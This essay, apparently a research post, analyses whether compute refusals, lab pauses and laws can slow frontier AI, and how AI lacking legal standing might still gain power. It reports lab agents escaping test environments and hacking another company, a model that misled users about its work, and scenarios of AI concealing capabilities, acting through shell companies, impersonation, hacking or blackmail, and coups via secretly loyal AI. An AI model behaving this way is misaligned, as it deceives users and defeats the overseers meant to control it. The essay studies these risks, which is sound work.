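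Most of those 474 gigawatts of demand were probably never going to materialize. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, recounts that the chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the demand would not arrive. The order also might not apply to projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power on site, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, calls the order narrower than New York's statewide moratorium.

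The pause also did not switch anything off. In Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings on a large AI campus by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, three months into the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

In September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits, but campaigners soon found that the state was still approving some. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, and the first data-centre permit after that seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. The pause on grid connections remained. Abbott had tied it to the audit, and ERCOT planned to present its findings on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused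 until legislators passed new laws.

If a laboratory's compute grows 5-fold a year and a four-month pause holds up every new chip, the laboratory will run four months behind its plan once growth resumes, with roughly 42% less compute on any given date than it would have had. If only a fifth of its compute depends on the affected sites, the loss is about 8%. The Texas pause probably reduced any one laboratory's compute by less than that, because it affected projects that had yet to secure a connection and developers could look elsewhere. A longer pause in several states at once would cause a larger loss.

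### If compute stopped growing

Now suppose the refusal is complete and a laboratory gets no new compute. Before the freeze, its compute grew fivefold a year and its software became three times as efficient, so its effective compute grew 15-fold. The fivefold rate is the top of the range Epoch AI gave in 2024 for growth in the compute used for leading training runs, and the threefold software gain is the figure Cunningham and colleagues use. By comparison, Anthropic's total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, though spending is only a loose guide to computing power.

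After the freeze, effective compute grows 3-fold a year. To get back to 15-fold, software has to fit more of its old progress into each year:

ln 15 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5.

Software therefore has to progress about 2.5 times as fast as before. If software had been improving 6-fold a year, the total would have been 30-fold and the required speed-up would be ln 30 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.9. This is lower because the laboratory would have been relying less on new chips.

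| Growth in compute before the freeze | Growth in software efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Speed-up needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.5 |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.9 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The last row matches the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Forethought takes from Epoch AI. A partial refusal would require a smaller speed-up in software progress. In the first example, if compute still doubled every year instead of growing 5-fold, a speed-up of about 1.8 times would make up the difference.

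Anthropic may already have reached speed-ups of this size. The rough calculation from METR's figures, which assumes that half of AI progress comes from software, put the company's software progress at 2.8 times its old rate. If its compute had stopped growing in October 2026 and its software had kept improving at that pace, its overall progress would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate, still faster than in 2025. By the same calculation, OpenAI's progress would have fallen to about two thirds of its old rate, because its overall pace has risen by only about 17%.

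But software progress also depends on compute for experiments, which would stop growing too. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can at most double research output. A 2.5-fold speed-up would then be impossible, and a 1.9-fold speed-up would take 19 times the labour.

### How long a laboratory could carry on without customers

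Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or stop with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its compute spending whatever happens (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Reuters put the share that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay regardless of use, at about 80% of an earlier total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Investors rightly see this mismatch as a danger, but it also protects capability growth for a while, because Anthropic would still have the computing capacity if customers left.

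A laboratory that lost every customer would at first have more compute for research. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and says that demand has consistently exceeded supply. At least 66% of its compute goes to training, research and internal use. If nobody outside the company used its models, it could switch the rest to research and increase the compute for these uses by up to half.

If Anthropic lost all its revenue at the end of September 2026, its reserves would cover its commitments for about 19 months. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and accessible investments in June. Commitments of $70.7 billion fall due in the 12 months from the end of September, which would leave about $61 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will then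 cost an average of $103 billion a year, which would use up the remaining money in about seven months. Salaries would shorten the 19 months somewhat. The planned share sale, which could raise up to $64.4 billion, would add about seven months if it went through before the customers left.

When the money ran out, the laboratory would not only stop growing but also lose most of its chips, because it rents or leases them and their owners would take them back.

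From 2027, a competitor could take back a large share of Anthropic's compute within a few months, even if Anthropic still had plenty of customers and money. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips, which is more than a third of the $103 billion. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

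Lenders and investors could also stop providing new money before revenue fell, because they act on what they expect. A laboratory that looked likely to lose its customers would immediately struggle to finance its next order, although chips it had already ordered would keep arriving for as long as it could pay. Anthropic says that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it could place no new orders from today, a shortage would start to affect its training runs in a year or more.

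### Could the software loop finish first?

The best reply to the argument from money comes from people who expect a software intelligence explosion. They can accept all of this and still say that a year or two is enough. Outsiders control the supply of new chips, but if AI improves its own software fast enough on existing chips, their refusal to supply more will come too late to matter.

Forethought describes one scenario in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and another in which it improves a millionfold or more. If software improves 3-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. At 2.8 times that pace, the estimate for Anthropic, the same gain takes about 27 months. With the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden guess would follow full automation, a thousandfold gain takes about nine months and a millionfold gain about 19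 months.

A laboratory with 19 months of reserves would run out of money before the loop, at its present speed, produced a thousandfold gain. A fully automated laboratory would reach that gain with ten months of reserves left, if Davidson and Houlden are right about the speed-up and the shortage of experiments does not stop it. The timing of a refusal matters as much as its size. Losing customers well before AI can automate research would probably prevent the laboratory from ever automating it, because the laboratory could not buy the chips it needs in the meantime. Losing them just afterwards might change very little for a year.

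Anthropic seems to be planning with this in mind. Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. His interpretation should carry some weight, but the company's prospectus is written to sell shares, and a plan to close the loop is little evidence of when that will happen.

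Even a fast loop might only postpone the dependence on outsiders. If software progress stalled after a thousandfold gain, as in the first of Forethought's scenarios, the laboratory would have far better AI but would still need to buy chips. In the second scenario, AI would have advanced enough to shorten the delays in designing and making chips, but other companies would still own the factories.

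## Ask who can withdraw the permission to train

A laboratory's managers can stop the software loop long before its money or chips run out. The separating reply assumes that the laboratory has already given its AI systems the compute, code and data they need, but the laboratory can usually take these back. OpenAI and Anthropic both took some of them back in 2026.

### Who can stop what

Training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it each require separate permission, and someone who can block one may be unable to block the others.

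| Who | How they could act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's managers | Give an order | Training, internal use or release, as they choose |
| Its board | Instruct the managers or replace them | The same, if staff and investors go along |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Take back rented chips or refuse new ones | Everything that runs on the lost chips |
| Courts | Forbid an activity, or order the company to delete data or models | Whatever the order covers |
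| Governments | Pass and enforce laws | Mostly release, under the laws now in force |

A board has less power in practice than its formal authority suggests. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and he was back within five days. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, a safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt the release of a model, but the terms don't explicitly give it the same power over training or internal use.

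Legal orders can be drastic but take time. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* mentions that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI started its largest training run of the summer while that suit was pending.

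### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's two main pauses of 2026 came after its own AI agents acted without authorisation. The agents got out of closed test environments and, in July, got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

On 18 August, OpenAI described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then cleared each kind of work separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations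 continued.

The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI has not published when the large run should have begun. If the July incident caused the whole delay, the delay lasted at most about seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes it as the product of the company's largest training run ever. The run that OpenAI had held back was for later versions of Astra, so the September release is not evidence that the hold had no effect.

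The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. Coding agents need tools to edit and run programs, so OpenAI's researchers presumably lost their best agents as well as their training runs. They could still have used older models, since the order covered only the most capable ones.

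News reports disagree about the date of the incident that triggered the pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, gives 2 September. NDTV Profit gives 20 September, as does The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. The Tribune quotes a statement from OpenAI that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which points to 20 September. The Reuters date is probably a typo that left out the zero. The wider pause may have been a few days shorter than 11, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and extended the pause to everything else later.

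Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Three weeks after the restart, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research announced that they had found several more, according to KSL. The two organisations could tell the public about these weaknesses, but OpenAI's managers still decided whether to train or stop.

No court or regulator appears to have ordered either pause. OpenAI attributes both to its own safety standards, and in May OpenAI (2026) had described some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law required. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, earlier in the summer, the company had also paused an internal trial of a single model for long tasks when the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. It restored limited access after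 adding new tests and monitoring.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

In August, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

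The two statements are compatible because a laboratory can close some practice environments and train on the rest. Anthropic finished training two new models between August and October, and METR counted both when it estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Even if this pause slowed Anthropic, its progress in those months was still fast by its past standards.

### A cancelled release

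OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release at the end of September because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Digital Trends says the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs alone, but sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on without checking with them. OpenAI treats this decision as separate from the September pause. It hopes to build later GPT-6 models from the same *base model* (the model as it stands after pretraining).

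OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra before launch fits the claim that access limits slow only AI's effect on the world better than any other event of 2026. Customers never got the model, while OpenAI kept the base model and whatever it had learned from the failure. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reprints a remark by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the bar is extremely high for models OpenAI delivers to users. Such a standard does not by itself stop a company's own researchers from using a model.

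A cancelled release can still slow capability growth indirectly, because the developer loses revenue and the chance to learn from customers. The loss was probably small in this case, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its leading models without access to the live internet. cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* explains that the models still have to learn to search for information and use web applications, so OpenAI built them an "offline world" of stored web pages. The company also uses simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express. The rule has no end date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes OpenAI as saying it will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access".

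OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which counts against the view that a model must be connected to the world to improve. The company has a commercial interest in making its models capable, so it would be unlikely to give up live access indefinitely if the skills it sells depended on it.

But the rule is weak evidence against Reed's argument that most skills need practice outside the laboratory. The stored pages came from outside, and they go out of date unless somebody collects new ones. They also do not react. A model can learn from a stored page how to find a supplier's price list, but if it haggles with a simulated supplier, it learns only what the simulation's designers knew about suppliers. The word "most" in the rule also suggests that some evaluations still need outside access.

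The rule restricts what the models can access during training, but OpenAI can still get new data and reports of failures from its customers, employees and contractors. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, notes that the method's effectiveness compared with training on the open internet remains unknown. One useful test would be to compare the models' scores in the offline environment with their success on live websites. If the scores kept rising while success on live websites stalled, the lack of live access would matter for capability growth.

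The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, whom UNN also quotes, thinks that a stricter measure, separating AI data centres from the internet altogether, would mean placing research teams inside them. He calls this "a huge overhead" and doubts that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. OpenAI's rule probably imposes much less overhead because its researchers can stay at their desks.

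### What the laws cover

Many rules for AI companies apply when a company releases a model. A company that kept a model for its own research would avoid those rules at the time when the model might be contributing most to capability growth.

| Rule | State in late 2026 | Internal use | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies must assess and report the risks | None |
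| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Mostly exempt if purely internal | None, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None |

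California's law goes furthest in regulating what AI developers do internally. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The law does not let an official halt a training run.

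New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban. Even the stronger bill would have restricted deployment, not training.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies that follow its code of practice must still assess a model's risks during development if they intend to sell it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, therefore covers risks from the development, storage and use of its models as well as from deployment. But the Commission's strongest sanction is to keep a model off the European market, which is no threat to a laboratory that does not plan to sell it.

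Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might notice dangerous internal use that no customer would see. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore the auditor or leave.

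Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, had raised this kind of objection to OpenAI's August announcement. According to the technology site tbreak, she described it as "safety by press release" and questioned whether safeguards that companies choose for themselves can be enough when no government supervises them. The September pause is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI stopped even its internal use of its best models without being ordered to. But it doesn't show what a company would do if it disagreed with its critics about the danger.

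OpenAI has argued that companies should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Such a law would apply directly to capability growth, including growth that never leads to a product. But it would only inform the public, and a government that wanted to act on the information would need further powers.

### How much time did the pauses cost?

OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure, and nobody else seems to have published a measurement. So we can only put rough bounds on the delay.

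The August and September pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Suppose that all progress stopped for those 25 days and that OpenAI never caught up. On its internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's best models have been improving by 16.4 points a year, so it would have lost

16.4 × 25/365 ≈ 1.1 points.

If instead all progress depended on the large run, and the July incident delayed that run by the full seven weeks, the August loss would be larger. Adding the September pause would bring the total to about two months, or 2.7 points. Both figures are probably too high. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and researchers whose runs had stopped could still write code, analyse old results and plan new experiments. A delay of a few weeks seems most likely.

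This is too small to detect in public benchmark scores, because estimates of a year's progress already differ by about as much and model release dates shift for many other reasons.

The new safeguards may cost as much time as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that it monitors. If this applied to all of a laboratory's compute, the same work would need 1.2 times as many chips. A laboratory whose effective compute was growing 15-fold a year would make up the difference in

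ln 1.2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.07 years,

or about 25 days. If only half the compute needed monitoring, the delay would be about 13 days. The cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, but the delay stays about the same length, because a constant tax on compute lowers its level and not its growth rate. Even safeguards that used up half of all compute would put such a laboratory only about three months behind. A rule that limited how fast compute could grow would have a much larger effect over several years.

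OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This could take far more resources than monitoring if the evidence becomes harder to obtain as models improve. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would reduce the resources some safeguards need.

### Can anyone make a pause last?

The events of 2026 show that institutions can control capability growth inside a laboratory. OpenAI had the chips, the code and the money, and its managers still stopped its most advanced work. The models had no right to object and no way to appeal. Here their lack of standing does affect capability growth, because an AI system cannot defend the access it has. But legal rights would matter mainly if the company wanted to stop for good, and so far the companies have wanted to continue.

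Competition is the main reason to doubt that a longer pause would hold. When one laboratory stops, its rivals can carry on. Suppose two laboratories each improve by 16 points a year, and the leader is 2 points ahead, which is about six weeks of progress. If the leader pauses for 25 days, it loses 1.1 points and stays in front, so the world's best model is 1.1 points worse than it would have been. If the leader pauses for six months, it loses 8 points, but the world's best model is only 2 points worse, because the rival's model is now the best. In general,

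loss at the frontier = the smaller of the leader's loss and its lead.

This assumes the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader. A rival that learned from the leader's products, or felt less pressure once the leader stopped, would slow down too, and the loss would be larger.

Anthropic has adopted much the same reasoning as policy. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a close race will almost never have that lead, so the condition removes most of what the pledge promised.

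Still, competition did not prevent OpenAI from stopping twice and cancelling a release, even though Anthropic had said in August that it had no need to slow down. Sceptics can point out that both pauses were short and OpenAI ended them itself. OpenAI would reply that it stopped for as long as the repairs took. The record fits both explanations, since OpenAI considered its repairs good enough within weeks each time. Telling them apart would require a case in which repairs took much longer than a rival needed to catch up.

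Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address the problem on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Removing a rival's advantage would take coordination on pace, which no company can achieve by itself. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and at the end of the month Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

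A government could in principle stop every laboratory in its territory at once, so that none gained on its domestic rivals. It would need a law that covers training and internal use, inspectors who could tell whether a company was obeying it, and a way to deal with laboratories abroad. None of the four sets of rules above provides all three.

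## Judge what lack of standing does to deployment, power and takeover

No government appears to have stopped a training run. Institutions restrain AI mainly outside the laboratory, where companies decide whether to use it, banks decide whom to deal with and soldiers decide whom to obey. Lack of standing limits AI in some of these places but, contrary to the separating reply, not in all of them, because an AI system can often act through a person or company that has standing, and some acts require none.

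### Why deployment is slow

The fullest case for slow deployment is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

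Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations stick to methods they understand. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a study of about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complicated models are harder to test. One input to the sepsis tool that failed in hospitals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in internal tests the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had made.

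New machines also require people to reorganise their work. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Products also improve slowly when errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement, because nobody could safely put millions of half-trained cars on the road.

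According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, and they discuss limits on the methods separately. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the point to self-improving AI and adds that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". The diffusion argument therefore supports the separating reply, because it implies slow external impact whatever happens to capability.

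The argument depends on the distinction between capability and power. Power here means roughly a system's ability to change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), complain that the word "intelligence" blurs the two. A system could be brilliant at its work and have no say in what anyone did with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the power, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

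Current figures are consistent with AI spreading slowly among firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. If the share kept rising by three percentage points every six months, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so it may happen sooner. Older data are little help because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It now asks about AI use in any business function, where it used to ask only about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

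A count of firms gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. In McKinsey's May and June survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, which helps to explain why McKinsey's figure is so much higher.

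Among those large organisations, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. Four in five respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

This slowness comes mostly from testing products and changing routines, and very little of it comes from a lack of standing. Electric motors also spread slowly, although they did not need legal personality, and a company that buys an AI product does not need anyone else to recognise the AI. Standing matters directly where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility, as with a prescription or a company's audited accounts. A doctor can let AI do most of the work and then sign, but has to read what it produced. If a case takes the doctor 20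 minutes without AI and responsible checking takes five, even a perfect and instantaneous AI lets that doctor handle only four times as many cases.

Some workers use AI before their employers adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, which is higher than the share of firms, even when weighted by employment. This gap gives some support to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

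Kapoor and Narayanan's diffusion argument also leaves out misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that they made a different argument about misuse because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

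Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would gain a few months at most, since freely available models soon catch up. They would rather strengthen other defences, such as the screening of synthetic biology orders, because making a biological weapon takes materials and equipment as well as knowledge. Such screening is a check on standing, because the supplier has to ask who is ordering and why. It could stop a stranger with a capable AI, but probably not someone who could order through a real laboratory's account.

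### Acting on borrowed standing

To acquire power, an AI system would need money, computers, workers and influence. Some of these change hands only if people recognise someone's standing, but it doesn't have to be the AI's.

| Act | Who has to recognise the actor | What an AI without standing could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open a bank account | A bank, which checks identity | Use its owner's or a user's account |
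| Hold cryptocurrency | Nobody | Generate a key |
| Rent computing power | A cloud company, which wants a paying customer | Use somebody's account, or break into machines |
| Sign a contract | The other party, and a court if they quarrel | Sign for a company, which the contract then binds |
| Hire people | The workers, who mainly want to be paid | Pay through an intermediary or pose as a human |
| Change someone's mind | Nobody, apart from the platform that carries the message | Talk to them |

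The law already deals with software that acts for others. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, a company's software can form a contract even if no employee reviews it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal disagreed. Because the chatbot had no legal standing, the airline was liable for what the chatbot had promised.

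An AI system with a willing sponsor therefore loses little by having no standing of its own. Lack of standing hinders an AI much more when it acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, because it must then deceive, steal or find new sponsors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists ways it might do so, such as working through a shell company, impersonating humans, hacking, selling services, and paying, persuading or blackmailing people.

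Carlsmith's example of an attempt that would be easy to stop is an AI that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, but the laboratory notices and shuts it down. Opening a wallet doesn't require anyone's recognition, so the laboratory's control over the machine is what stops the AI. In his harder case, an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Lack of standing doesn't prevent this either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone there admitting them.

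Lack of standing hinders large operations more than small ones. An AI with some stolen cryptocurrency could pay a freelancer and perhaps rent a few servers. It could hardly rent enough chips to train a leading model, because suppliers at that scale want to know who their customers are. Carlsmith adds that manufacturing and scientific work can need a lot of infrastructure, which people tend to notice.

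Lack of standing could slow an escaped AI's capability growth as well as its external impact, because it would have to obtain compute by theft, deception or purchase before it could train a better successor. The reply that separates capability growth from external impact assumes that the AI stays in the laboratory. An escaped AI would be in roughly the position the sceptics describe. An AI could avoid this problem by staying in the laboratory, behaving well and letting the laboratory keep paying for its compute.

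### Where takeover needs other people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let it dominate the world completely. In his best-known scenario, an AI becomes very good at improving itself, prepares in secret while hiding what it can do, and acts openly once resistance would be useless. It would need people mainly while it prepared. Even an AI that could design proteins at will, like the one Yudkowsky imagined in his answer to Chollet, would need somebody to make the first batch.

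Carlsmith argues that, by 2070, people may be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power. People will have strong reasons to deploy such systems, and versions that seek power in unintended ways may be much easier to build than safe ones while looking just as attractive. Some of these systems might then do more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. This might continue until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, which he would count as an existential catastrophe. He put the overall chance at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. His argument does not require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI.

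Deployment gives AI systems access through their owners' standing, so at that point institutions are part of the problem. Institutions are more likely to help later, when misbehaving systems try to extend their power to whole societies. Carlsmith stresses that systems that outperform the best individual workers may not outperform the best human groups, which would have good technology and trustworthy AI of their own. He thinks people might well contain even serious failures through recalls, new laws and international agreements. But systems that expect this might behave well for years after deployment, until resistance had become too weak to stop them.

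In *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a takeover by people. They worry that AI could surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that only a few senior officials would have access to it. They say the people most likely to use it for a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, all of whom already have plenty of standing.

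People trying to seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse, as the *AI-enabled coups* summary explains. AI systems could replace them. These systems might be loyal only to one leader, or have a secret loyalty inserted during development. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

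| Takeover | Where others must cooperate | Whose standing would serve |
|---|---|---|
| One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Secret preparation, which takes money, computers and physical work | People whom it pays or deceives |
| AI systems gradually disempower humanity | Deployment, and later growth in the face of resistance | The companies that deploy them |
| A small group seizes power | Putting AI into the army and the government | The group's own offices |

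None of these takeovers needs recognition at the final stage, because by then nobody can overrule whoever has taken control. The argument from standing is weakest against takeover by a small group, since people with the authority to do so can give every order that puts AI into the army.

In that case, the AI's lack of standing may even help the plotters. A civil servant who receives an illegal order can refuse it, resign and testify in court. An AI system has no legal right to do any of this, and would refuse only if its developers had trained it to. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable ones among several parties, and having governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures limit what powerful people can do with AI, and a law denying AI legal personality would not put any of them in place.

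### Does standing hold firm as capability rises?

A capable AI might persuade people to grant it recognition. The argument from standing leaves this out, because it assumes that recognition stays equally hard to gain however capable AI becomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Early AI systems had been, on average, no more persuasive than people.

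In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the results in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
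|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Most tried again after training with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

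The AI seems to have won simply by writing more. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

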